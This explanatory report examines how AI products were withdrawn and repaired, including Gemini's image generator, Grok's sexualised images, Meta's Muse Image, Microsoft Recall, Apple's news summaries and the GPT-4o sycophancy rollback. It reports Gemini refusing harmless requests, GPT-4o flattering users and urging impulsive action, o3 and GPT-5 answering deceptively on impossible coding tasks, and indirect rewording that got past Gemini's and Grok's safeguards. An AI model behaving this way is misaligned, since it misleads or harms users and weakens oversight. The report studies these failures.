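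Despite these powers, the public record is incomplete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that NHTSA has kept its total count of Waymo's school bus incidents confidential. In Austin's published record, 19 of 25 violations came before the update was complete, whereas NHTSA says most of the incidents it counted came afterward. The agency must therefore know of many incidents that Austin's count, which runs to mid-January, leaves out, and outsiders cannot calculate how much the remedy helped.

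## Paused image generators at Google, xAI and Meta

Waymo was legally required to explain why it recalled its software. A company that withdraws an image generator usually has no such duty, so outsiders depend on what it chooses to publish. But anyone with an account can test a fix by entering the same prompt before and after it and comparing the images.

### Google: a published cause and a six-month pause

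In early February 2024, Google let users of its Gemini chatbot create pictures of people with its Imagen 2 model. Users soon found that it put people of varied ethnicity into scenes where they made no historical sense, such as the German army of the Second World War. It also refused some ordinary requests. About three weeks after the launch, Google voluntarily paused images of people in response to criticism.

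Raghavan (2024), a senior vice-president at Google, gave two causes for Gemini's image generation errors in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Raghavan wrote that Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity, but that the tuning failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Raghavan added that the model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and treated harmless requests as sensitive.

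Raghavan's explanation is specific enough for outsiders to test. A repaired tool should depict historical scenes accurately, draw "a white veterinarian with a dog" (one of his examples) as described, and show a variety of people when asked for football players in general. Raghavan did not explain why Google's checks before the launch had missed both faults, which might have helped Google improve its other products too.

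Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before the function came back, but set no date. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, said within days that he hoped to restore it in a few weeks, but it took six months. Google's *New in Gemini* announced the return in August 2024, along with a new model, Imagen 3. English-speaking subscribers to the paid versions of Gemini got images of people first. Li reported in *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users* that some free users began to get them early in 2025, about a year after the pause.

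The delay counts somewhat in Google's favour. News coverage had faded long before August, so a company waiting only for that could have restored the function in the spring. But Google may also have found it easier to wait for its next model than to repair the old one.

Google announced that the new version would not make photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, pictures of minors, or very violent or sexual scenes. These limits are weak evidence of a repair, because Raghavan had already listed violence, sexual content and real people among the things Google tuned the first version to avoid, and none of them had caused the failure. The improved evaluation sets and red-teaming (attempts by testers to make the system misbehave) are more relevant, but the announcement gave no results from either. This is close to a repaired return because Google named the cause, replaced the model and gradually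 restored the feature, although outsiders could not verify that the cause was gone.

A later test suggests that Google's image tools are still biased. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026) reports that *The Guardian* asked several chatbots to remove the hijab from a woman in an AI-generated picture. ChatGPT and Grok did so. Gemini at first refused, replying that it could not remove clothing or head coverings from photographs of real people without their consent. When the reporters asked it to make the woman look more "western", it produced a picture of her without the hijab.

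This small test covered image editing rather than historical accuracy, so it cannot show whether the 2024 fault came back. In 2024 Gemini added variety that the request ruled out, while in this test it relied on the stereotype that western women don't wear hijabs, though many do. The safeguard blocked a direct request but allowed an indirect one with the same result.

### Grok: one partial restriction after another

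xAI's chatbot Grok works inside the social network X, and SpaceX now owns both businesses. In late December 2025, after X introduced a one-click editing function, large numbers of users asked Grok to alter photographs of real people, and its account posted the results publicly. Many of the pictures sexualised women who had not consented, and some sexualised children.

The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) estimated that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, including at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) used a sample to estimate about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. The first estimate works out to roughly 200,000 sexualised images a day and the second to 270,000.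 The two agree fairly well, given that the newspaper counted only images of women and meant its figure to be conservative.

xAI gave almost no account of the cause. Fatimah's *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (2026) quoted a post from Grok's X account: "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them." That account also publishes text generated by the model, so readers could not be sure that anyone at xAI had written the post. Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026) reported that xAI described the problem as an "isolated" lapse. Neither statement identified which safeguard had failed, or why.

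On 9 January 2026 xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers. According to Fortune (2026), this cut off most users and could in theory make abusers easier to identify, because xAI had subscribers' card details. Experts, regulators and victims objected that the change did not solve the problem. Google had also brought images of people back for paying users first, but it had changed the model beforehand, whereas xAI's subscribers could still make the same pictures as before.

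In a second step on 14 January, X stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing for all users, including the subscribers whom the first step had exempted. According to X's statement, quoted by DW, the company also blocked users from generating such pictures "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". This geographic block left the function in place wherever the law allowed it, which suggests that X was managing its legal risk more than correcting what it saw as a fault.

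### What the retests found

X applied the block in Britain, among other places, to comply with a law against creating such images without consent. TechSpot (2026) reported that journalists at *The Verge* could still get round it there with free accounts. The British government had claimed "vindication", and the media regulator Ofcom had welcomed the change but kept its investigation open.

*Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reported that a think tank found nudity or sexual activity in the overwhelming majority of the Grok users' content it examined in mid-January. This is weaker evidence, because X had promised to protect real people, not to ban nudity.

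The most useful retest is Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). After X announced its limits, nine reporters repeatedly asked Grok for sexualised images and told it that the people shown did not consent. Grok still complied at times. A fuller version, LexisNexis' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times*, adds that Grok's public account was producing fewer such images, but that the chatbot complied even after warnings that the subjects were vulnerable or would be humiliated. According to Devdiscourse's *Controversy Over Elon Musk's Grok* (2026), the rival systems ChatGPT and Meta's AI declined similar requests from the reporters.

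The reporters stated outright that nobody had consented, so misunderstanding cannot explain Grok's answers. Rivals' refusals also make it hard to argue that no company knew how to prevent this. But a few dozen requests cannot show how often the safeguards failed or how many ordinary users were still getting such pictures.

The restrictions worked best on the public account, where everyone could see the results. This did some good, since much of the harm to victims comes from other people seeing the images. But a company that responds to scrutiny would also be expected to fix the public account first, because a private chat attracts no attention until someone tests it.

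IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that *WIRED* checked again in June 2026 and found Grok's image service still hosting sexualised pictures and videos of well-known women. xAI removed the ones *WIRED* pointed out. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same investigation, counts dozens of them and explains that users had learned to word their requests indirectly. Some of the pictures were stylised and others looked like photographs. Removing the examples a journalist has found is containment and does not prevent users from generating more.

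### Grok in late 2026

Officials have moved more slowly than journalists. Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January and had reached no findings when it updated *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on 14 October. By then it had narrowed the case to X's duties over illegal content. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* notes that Ofcom cannot investigate the separate Grok service for producing illegal images, because British online safety law does not cover material that a chatbot generates in that way. The law therefore offers the least protection when Grok is used privately, where Reuters also found its safeguards weakest.

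Ofcom did find a different fault at X, which in certain circumstances let users who had not proved their age see pornography that X was supposed to hide from them. X changed the system immediately when Ofcom raised this, so the company can act fast on a specific fault that a regulator has documented. Nobody outside xAI has been able to describe the Grok fault that precisely, and xAI has not done so either.

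According to InternetUA, Canada's privacy commissioner preliminarily found that xAI may have broken federal privacy law by failing to build in adequate protections from the start. The commissioner had not yet seen evidence that the new restrictions worked.

Two states dispute the cause given in January, which was lapses in the company's own safeguards. *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November. Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards and promoted a "spicy mode" to attract users, so that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". In its November statement, the company concentrated on criminal users, saying that such material is "abhorrent", has no place in Grok or on X, and should lead to prosecution of the individuals who try to create it.

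If Virginia is right that the cause was a decision about what kind of product to sell, a better filter would not remove it. No court has tested this claim yet. Willis (2026), in *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*, reported a third state's lawsuit on 1 December. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, reported that the British MP Jess Asato has asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok. A court order would prevent the company from quietly relaxing the limits it had chosen for itself.

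Before the failure, Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports so far mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. A future report that covered Grok properly would be one of the few signs of institutional learning that outsiders could check.

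The European Commission's investigation of X is still open. Since the beginning of December 2026, the EU has also banned AI tools for making such images. Any safeguards Grok now has in Europe are legally required, so they are no longer evidence of what xAI would do by choice.

xAI never fully withdrew Grok's image generator, and attention never faded, so Grok does not fit the pattern in which a company waits for attention to fade and then brings a product back. By May SpaceX had told potential investors that it had set aside $530 million for legal complaints, including some about Grok. Even under that pressure, the restrictions had gaps five months after xAI introduced them. The latest of these tests of sexualised images was *WIRED*'s in June, so the safeguards may have improved since. *The Guardian*'s test in October does not show whether they have, because it asked for nothing sexual and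 used a picture of a woman who did not exist.

### Muse Image: what Meta removed and what it kept

Meta's July 2026 pullback was faster but also narrower than some headlines suggested. Meta removed only the function that let users put someone into a picture by typing the @-name of a public Instagram account. PYMNTS's *Meta Shuts Down AI Image Tool Following Backlash* (2026) and Creator Handbook both gave the impression that it had withdrawn the whole tool.

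*Introducing Muse Image* (2026), Meta's launch announcement, describes the features and includes a short note the company added about the removal. Users could still create pictures from text, edit photographs and blend several into one. Meta also kept more than 30 effects for Instagram Stories and image generation in WhatsApp. PPC Land noted that Meta still planned to bring Muse Image to Facebook and Messenger, and to advertisers within weeks.

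The function Meta removed was an important shortcut because a stranger had needed only a username to use someone's pictures. But Muse Image still accepts photographs, so anyone can save a picture from a public account and upload it. Meta did not explain in its announcement what limits, if any, it places on editing pictures of other people.

The main objection was that Meta had switched the function on without asking users. It excluded private accounts and users under 18 but included everyone else. PYMNTS reported that people got no notice when someone used their likeness, that some could not find the setting on launch day, and that switching it off did not affect pictures already made. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA called anything short of "a clear and conspicuous opt-in" unacceptable, according to The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026). The union praised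 Meta for the removal a day later.

In a four-sentence note, Meta said it had meant to give people control over whether others could use their public content, and that it had "heard the feedback". The note included no conditions for a return and no mention of the pictures users had made in those three days. As with Tesla's rolling stops, the function had worked as the company intended, so the useful explanation would have been why Meta's reviewers approved a default that drew objections within days.

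Meta had not announced a return of the function by early December 2026, but five months is a short time, and Meta brought face recognition back to Facebook for new purposes about three years after shutting it down. The phrase "no longer available" does not commit Meta to keeping the function off. If it does return, anyone can check it against SAG-AFTRA's demand by seeing whether the setting is on or off by default in a new account.

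### What the companies disclosed

| | Google: Gemini | xAI: Grok | Meta: Muse Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pullback | February 2024, all images of people | 9 and 14 January 2026, partial limits | 10 July 2026, one function |
| Source of pressure | Users and press | Users, press, victims and several governments | Users, celebrities and a union |
| Stated cause | Two specific faults | "Lapses in safeguards" | "Missed the mark" |
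| Stated conditions for return | Significant improvement and extensive testing | None | None |
| Return | August 2024 for subscribers, early 2025 for some free users | Never fully withdrawn | None announced |
| What had changed | New model and new tests, results not in the announcement | Limits by user, country and type of picture | Function removed |
| Later problems | Stereotyped edit in a small test | Failures in retests from January to June 2026 | None known |

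Raghavan also wrote that Gemini's pictures had "missed the mark", but he explained how. Of the three companies' statements, only Google's gave outsiders a fault to look for and a condition to hold the company to. Gemini's image generator was also the only one of the three products that came back clearly changed. Three cases are too few to show that disclosure leads to better repairs, and the link could run the other way, because a fault is easier to describe once a company understands it. Google's explanation was also less incriminating. Too much variety in pictures is embarrassing, but a full account of how Grok came to sexualise children could be used against xAI in court.

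### Whether Meta learned from xAI

Companies can learn from each other's failures. A car maker that hears of a rival's faulty airbags, for example, can inspect its own. xAI published no cause that other companies could check for in their own systems. But the rest of the industry did learn from the Grok scandal, without going through one themselves, how people react when a social network lets strangers make pictures of them.

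Muse Image came out six months later, and some of its design looks careful, but this is not good evidence that Meta learned from xAI. Meta excluded minors and private accounts and let people opt out. It had a separate reason to be careful with minors, because it had been criticised over teenagers' use of its AI characters. Meta's AI had also refused the sexualised requests in Reuters' retest, but that was only weeks after the scandal, and it may already have refused such requests before then.

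The default setting is stronger evidence for the opposite conclusion. People had objected to Grok's pictures both because they were sexual and because the people shown had not consented. Meta seems to have prepared for the first objection but not the second. The reports on Muse Image describe people who found that strangers could use their faces without permission. They do not describe large numbers of sexualised pictures, although three days is little time for those to appear. Meta's managers almost certainly knew about the Grok story, so they may have considered consent and decided that an opt-out was enough. If so, Meta drew too narrow a lesson from xAI's experience.

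Meta responded much better than xAI. It removed the disputed function for everyone within three days, whereas xAI took longer to impose a first limit, which didn't affect paying users. Meta may have learned from xAI that half-measures prolong a scandal, which would help it withdraw faulty products sooner but not build better ones. Meta also had less to lose, since few people could have come to depend on a three-day-old function, while xAI had used permissive image generation to market Grok.

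xAI had missed a lesson from Google too. When Gemini's images of people returned in August 2024, Engadget's *Gemini will soon generate AI images of people again* contrasted the ban on identifiable individuals with the "problematic deepfakes" that Grok was already producing. So xAI had a public example of a stricter rule, and criticism of its own product, about 16 months before the flood of images on X. The 2026 failure was larger and more harmful than the earlier one, but it involved the same basic problem of realistic pictures of real people.

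Applying lessons from earlier failures can also cause new ones. Raghavan attributed Gemini's errors partly to Google's attempt to avoid known problems with image generation by making the model favour variety and caution in general. Meta would make a similar mistake if it responded to the complaint about Muse Image with a filter that refused every picture of a person, including ones the person had asked for. An opt-in would address the complaint more precisely, because people who like the idea could still use it.

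A preliminary finding about Meta's advertising business gives some reason to doubt that the company applies such lessons widely. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) accused Meta of failing to protect users from scam advertisements, including ones that use AI-generated or manipulated content to impersonate public figures. The Commission wrote that Meta appeared to have "failed to learn from previous experiences", since its first four annual risk reports had identified the danger, which remained largely unchanged. Meta can still contest the finding, and advertisements are a different product under different rules. But the impersonation ads raise the same problem as Muse Image, the use of people's likenesses without their consent, and Meta had years of experience with them.

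## Microsoft Recall and Apple's news summaries

Outsiders could test the image generators only by typing in requests, because the generators ran on company servers. Microsoft's Recall runs on the user's own computer, so researchers could open the files it saved and see how well Microsoft had protected them, before and after the company changed the design.

Recall is a Windows feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds. Software on the computer makes the text in each screenshot searchable, so a user can type "sofa" to find a shopping page they saw earlier. Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 for its new line of Copilot+ PCs and planned to release a preview on 18 June.

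### A readable record of everything on the screen

Beaumont, a security researcher, got Recall running before its release and reported in *Stealing everything you've ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC* (about 1 June 2024) that it saved the text it read in a plain-text database in the user's own folder. Several days of work took up only about 90 kilobytes, so a thief could copy months of someone's activity within seconds. Willison (2024), in *1st June 2024*, pointed out that malware now had a single, very valuable file to target.

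Microsoft had told the press that hackers could not access the data remotely, and it described the stored pictures as encrypted. Beaumont replied that this kind of encryption helps only if someone steals the laptop, because Windows decrypts files for whoever is logged in and for any malware running at the time. Beaumont then infected a test machine with a common password-stealing program. Microsoft's security software detected it but took more than ten minutes to act, and by then the program had stolen the Recall data.

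Beaumont also complained that another account on the same PC could read the database, that Recall was on unless the user switched it off, and that it did not exclude financial information. It also kept messages the user had deleted, including those set to disappear automatically. Beaumont urged Microsoft to withdraw Recall, rework it, and review the internal decisions that had led to the problem.

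### From a June launch to an April release

Microsoft at first tried to keep the 18 June launch date for its Recall preview. Its *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024), first posted on 7 June, announced that Recall would be off by default, that users would have to verify their identity before searching it, and that Microsoft had encrypted the search database. On 13 June the company withdrew the broad release and promised to give Recall to volunteer testers, called Windows Insiders, "in the coming weeks".

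This was a pullback by the definition used here because Microsoft had already announced the release, although few people had ever had the product. Microsoft acted after criticism from users and security researchers. It said it had "heard a clear signal" that it could improve the safeguards, but it did not acknowledge that outsiders had been able to read the data. Recall would have to meet Microsoft's "high standards for quality and security" before it returned, a condition too vague for anyone to check.

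Microsoft published a new design for Recall in September 2024, but ITPro's *Third time lucky?* reports that it then also missed an October target date. Windows Insiders had the new version by December, and owners of Copilot+ PCs began to receive it in April 2025, ten months late.

The delay probably made the product safer. The September design included protections that Microsoft had not announced on 7 June, so by launching on 18 June it would have released a hurried fix, much as Samsung did with its replacement phones.

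### The redesign, complaint by complaint

Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes the new version in enough detail to set against Beaumont's list.

| Complaint in 2024 | Microsoft's change | How far it answers the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| On unless the user switched it off | Off unless the user switches it on; users can also remove it | Fully |
| Anyone who copied the database could read it | Encryption of the pictures and the database | Fully, as far as testers could tell |
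| Other accounts on the PC could read it | Encryption keys tied to one user's identity | Mostly, unless someone else knows the user's PIN |
| Malware could read it while the user was logged in | Decryption only in a protected area, after a separate sign-in | Partly |
| It recorded financial details | A filter for sensitive content, on by default | Partly |
| It kept deleted and disappearing messages | Users can exclude apps, delete pictures and limit how long Recall keeps them | Only if the user acts |

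Keeping Recall off by default probably protects the most people, because malware cannot steal a record that Recall never made. It also means Microsoft will have fewer Recall users, since many people never change a default setting.

Recall's encryption has changed. A security chip in the computer protects the keys, and only code inside an "enclave" can use them. The enclave is a walled-off part of memory that the rest of Windows cannot read, even with administrator rights. Searches run inside it, and results leave only after the user signs in by face, fingerprint or PIN, with permission that expires after a while. Microsoft wrote that this restricts malware trying to "ride along" with the user's sign-in.

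The journalist Avram Piltch tested the new version in December 2024 for Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Recall screenshots credit cards and Social Security numbers*. The database seemed to have the same name and roughly the same location as in the spring, when researchers had opened it with an ordinary database program. Piltch could not open it, or the files that seemed to hold the screenshots. His test allows a direct comparison of the same component before and after the repair, which nobody could make for Gemini or Grok, although an expert might still be able to open the files.

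Piltch got into Recall with a four-digit PIN and could view the timeline from another computer through remote-access software. Once the user has set up Recall, Microsoft allows a PIN as a backup so that a broken sensor does not lock people out of their data. But Beaumont had reported that privacy specialists were extremely worried about domestic abuse. Someone who lives with the user is much more likely than a stranger to know the PIN, so the redesign protects users better against thieves than against people at home.

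### What the filter missed

Piltch also tested the filter that is supposed to stop Recall from saving screenshots that show passwords, card numbers or national identity numbers. It worked on the payment pages of two online shops. But Recall saved a card number typed into a text file next to the words "Capital One Visa", and a Social Security number in a loan application. It also saved the card details from a web form that Piltch had built, although the form explicitly asked for a credit card number. Microsoft responded by pointing to an earlier promise to keep improving the filter.

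Piltch repeated the test for *The Register* in the summer of 2025, after the general release. According to Tom's Guide's *Microsoft's Windows Recall is reportedly still capturing passwords and Social Security numbers* (2025), the filter kept out financial data, some passwords and most Social Security numbers. TweakTown's *Microsoft Recall is still screenshotting sensitive data like credit cards and passwords* attributes the uneven results to the filter's reliance on patterns and nearby words. The filter blanked out card details on a page containing the word "checkout", but Recall saved them after Piltch removed such words. BornCity's *Microsoft Recall still collect credit card data and passwords (July 2025)* (2025) concluded that the situation seemed unchanged after more than half a year.

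One journalist ran both tests and designed some of the examples to probe the filter's limits, so they do not show how often it fails in ordinary use. They do show a limit that will be hard to remove, because people keep passwords in plain notes with nothing beside them, and software that works only from a picture of the screen has little to identify them by. Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience*, a support page, says only that the filter "helps reduce" how much of this information Recall stores. As of July 2026, the page still labelled the whole product a preview.

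### What malware can take after the sign-in

In April 2026 the technologist Alexander Hagenah showed that malware on a user's PC could still copy each of Recall's screenshots as it passed through memory, without administrator rights. GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch* (2026) describes his tool, Total Recall Reloaded. Its predecessor, TotalRecall, extracted data from the unencrypted version of Recall.

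Hagenah did not break the encryption. PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again* reports that Hagenah called the enclave "rock solid" and located the weakness in the next step, where Recall sends decrypted pictures to an unprotected program that displays them.

Microsoft replied that this was not a vulnerability. It has a reasonable case, since in September 2024 it had already described the display program as "untrusted" and outside the enclave. The tool also does nothing that Windows forbids. Programs on a PC can generally do whatever the user can, and according to PC Gamer a full fix would probably require rebuilding the foundations of the operating system.

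But Beaumont's main complaint in 2024 was about this kind of malware, which runs while the owner is logged in. Microsoft had also promised to restrict programs that "ride along" with a sign-in, so users had reason to expect more protection than Hagenah found. The redesign has still made theft harder, because malware now has to wait for the user to sign in to Recall, whereas in 2024 a thief could copy the database at any time. This makes people who rarely search Recall much safer than before but helps daily users less.

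GeekWire also reports that criminals have written code to exploit Recall's screenshots, but it names no victims. Hagenah has reported other flaws to Microsoft and is withholding the details until the company fixes them.

### How far Microsoft repaired Recall

Microsoft fixed two faults in Recall before bringing it back, the default setting and the readable database, and both fixes have held up in tests so far. Recall's protection against malware on a running PC is better but incomplete, and its filter is unreliable.

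Some critics objected more to Recall keeping a record at all than to how poorly the record was protected, and encryption does not resolve their objection. In April 2025, when Recall was already opt-in and encrypted, the University of Pennsylvania's security office, for example, warned that it created "substantial and unacceptable" challenges for security, privacy and legality, and strongly urged administrators to disable it.

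The new default also gives no choice to the people a user talks to. If one person switches Recall on, it can save messages from friends who never agreed to that, including messages they expected to disappear. Signal, a messaging app known for its privacy, added its own protection in May 2025 (Schneier, 2025, *Signal Blocks Windows Recall*). It used a tool meant for copyright protection to hide its window, which works because Recall does not save copy-protected material. The objection resembles the one to Meta's tagging feature, where one user's choice also exposed someone else.

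There is less evidence that Microsoft learned anything beyond this product. Its September post lists months of test attacks by an internal security team, a review by an outside firm and an assessment of the risks to users, but gives no results from any of them. The post also does not explain why Microsoft had been ready to ship a plain-text record of people's screens in the same spring that its chief executive told staff to choose security over other priorities, although Beaumont had asked for a review of that question.

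Microsoft may now be changing its approach for commercial reasons. In January 2026, Windows Central's *You won* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company considered Recall in its current form a failure and was looking for ways to develop the idea, possibly under a new name. In April, fewer than 10% of Windows 11 PCs could run Recall. In October, *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* (Huculak, 2026) described an experimental Microsoft app called Context Vault, which saves only the pages, files and pictures a user chooses to keep. People have to install it from Microsoft's online store, according to TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall*.

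An app like this would meet the objection to automatic recording better than any part of the 2024 redesign. It could also create a new risk. Recall keeps its data on the PC, but the app Huculak describes can use AI models in the cloud and could let other companies' AI tools read what the user has saved. Microsoft has not confirmed a release or any link to Recall. Meanwhile, Recall itself may spread further. *Windows 11* (2026), a German news item, reported in November that Microsoft apparently plans a wider roll-out after some changes.

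### Apple's news summaries

Apple pulled back its news summaries because some were false, and it changed much less that outsiders could see. In October 2024 it had introduced notification summaries, in which a language model condenses several notifications from an app into a short overview. SlashGear's *This Controversial AI Feature Is Back With iOS 26* describes a summary, reported by BBC News, that falsely announced the arrest of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. iDownloadBlog's *iOS 26 beta 4 revives AI-summarized news notifications on your iPhone* describes another that made a false claim about the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare.

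After the BBC and other publishers complained, Apple switched the summaries off for news and entertainment apps in January 2025, according to 9to5Mac's *Here’s what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26*, and left them on for all other apps. Tom's Guide's *Apple Intelligence will summarize news again in iOS 26* notes that Apple promised changes in a later update. Apple did not set an accuracy standard that the summaries would have to meet.

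Apple brought back news summaries in July 2025 in a test version of its iPhone operating system, iOS 26. They were also in the finished version, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new*. Apple now asks users whether they want the summaries. Those who say yes see a red warning, quoted in 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." Each news summary appears in italics with a note that Apple's AI wrote it, and users can report a bad one or switch the feature off for a single app.

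Apple also told readers of Tom's Guide little about the summaries beyond a general claim of better quality. When a reporter for Ars Technica's *Apple Intelligence news summaries are back, with a big red disclaimer* asked what had improved, the company would not give specifics. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* soon showed new examples that ranged from funny to confusing. A few odd summaries or false headlines cannot establish how often either version failed, so they do not show that the new one is as bad as the old one.

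Apple labelled the risk, but the available evidence does not show that it reduced it. To show an improvement, Apple would have to run the same notifications through both versions and count the false summaries. It does not appear to have published such a comparison, or an error rate for either version.

### What a label can do

A redesign can make a failure less likely or less harmful, but with only a label, users have to allow for the same failure themselves. Apple may have both redesigned the summaries and labeled them, but users can see only the label, so they can't tell how much to trust the summaries.

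Labels still do some good. Part of the publishers' complaint was that Apple's errors appeared under their names, and italics and a note on each summary make it clearer that Apple produced it. Asking users first also means fewer people will see a false headline by accident. But the red warning appears when someone sets up the feature, perhaps months before a summary misleads them. Following its advice also defeats the purpose of the summaries, because a reader who checks each one against the original saves no time.

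Apple warns readers that its summaries may be wrong, which most of them knew after January 2025, but it doesn't say how often. The label on the bowel drug alosetron was more useful because it gave doctors a rate of harm that the FDA could later check.

Microsoft's more detailed account made its product easier to criticise. Microsoft had identified the enclave, the sign-in and the untrusted display program, so outsiders could compare Hagenah's finding with the company's promises. Apple's general claim of better quality was much harder to disprove, and Apple had little to gain from replacing it with a number.

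Apple's choice of where to put the warning also suggests that it was responding to complaints more than to a measured risk. AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26* reports that news and entertainment is the only category with a warning, while Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back in the Fourth Beta Builds* notes that Apple labels the summaries in every category "beta". The feature also summarises private messages, and a garbled summary of a relative's message could matter more to the reader than a garbled headline. But news publishers can compare a summary with the headline they wrote and complain in public, while someone who sends a text message will probably never see how the recipient's phone summarised it.

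## The GPT-4o rollback and the model's return

OpenAI pulled back GPT-4o, which had been in ChatGPT since May 2024, on two occasions and for different reasons. In April 2025 the company undid an update that had caused the model to flatter users. This fault was harder to catch than the errors in Apple's summaries, which news publishers could see and complained about, because many users liked the flattery. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, then restored it for paying users after protests. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in 2026.

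### An update that flattered its users

A sycophantic chatbot agrees with its users or praises them too readily, even when they are wrong or have a dangerous idea. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that, besides flattering users, the GPT‑4o update validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could endanger users' mental health, and that it had not paid enough attention to how many people now asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the rollback, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

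OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, users' criticism and its own data had convinced the company that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it voluntarily began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### How users' approval misled OpenAI

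OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

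A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 from users, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.77 to 0.63. If it counts for only 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, so training now rewards flattery even though the individual scores haven't changed.

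Users' approval then helped the update pass its tests. In an A/B test, OpenAI gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their ratings and usage with those for the current version. If people give flattering answers a thumbs-up, the test will favour a flattering model for the same reason the training did, so it is not an independent check on the training.

OpenAI's other tests also looked good. However, none of its release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users in the trial liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

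OpenAI's first statement had blamed only too much focus on short-term feedback, which *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* called a "paper thin" explanation. The second, on 2 May, was much better. In it, OpenAI described which checks it had run, what they had missed and whom it had overruled, which is close to the review of earlier checks that O'Brien and colleagues recommend. Google never explained why its checks had missed the faults in Gemini. However, OpenAI published no measurement of sycophancy in the withdrawn update, so outsiders could not tell how much worse it was than the previous version.

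### The promises and their later record

The two statements contain eleven main promises. Several refer to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave.

| Promise | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Train models away from sycophancy | Kept for GPT-5 |
| Test for sycophancy before release | Kept for GPT-5, harder to check for later models |
| Improve tests and A/B trials, and check behaviour against the Model Spec | Kept at least in part |
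| Block launches over behaviour problems, even if users like the model | Cannot be checked |
| Give hands-on testers more weight | Cannot be checked |
| Let volunteers try some updates early | Cannot be checked |
| Give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction | Cannot be checked |
| Make models more honest | Kept for GPT-5, by OpenAI's own tests |
| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | Kept in part |
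| Offer a choice of personalities | Kept |
| Explore ways for the public to influence default behaviour | Kept |

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for the model that replaced GPT-4o, provides the best evidence that the company acted on its findings. OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of conversations, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones.

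With the second measurement, OpenAI repaired part of its release process as well as the model. Its A/B test in April recorded what users liked, and by August the company was also using such tests to look for sycophancy.

However, both the training and the tests relied on OpenAI's own idea of sycophancy, so GPT-5 may have learned to avoid only the flattery that OpenAI's scoring detects. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, compares this to people who learn to flatter less obviously and so become harder to resist. It still regards the reduction in sycophancy as a large short-term improvement.

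The same system card supports the promise about honesty. When OpenAI gave its models coding tasks they could not complete, the reasoning version of GPT-5 answered deceptively 17% of the time, compared with 47% for its predecessor, o3.

### Fewer scores after GPT-5

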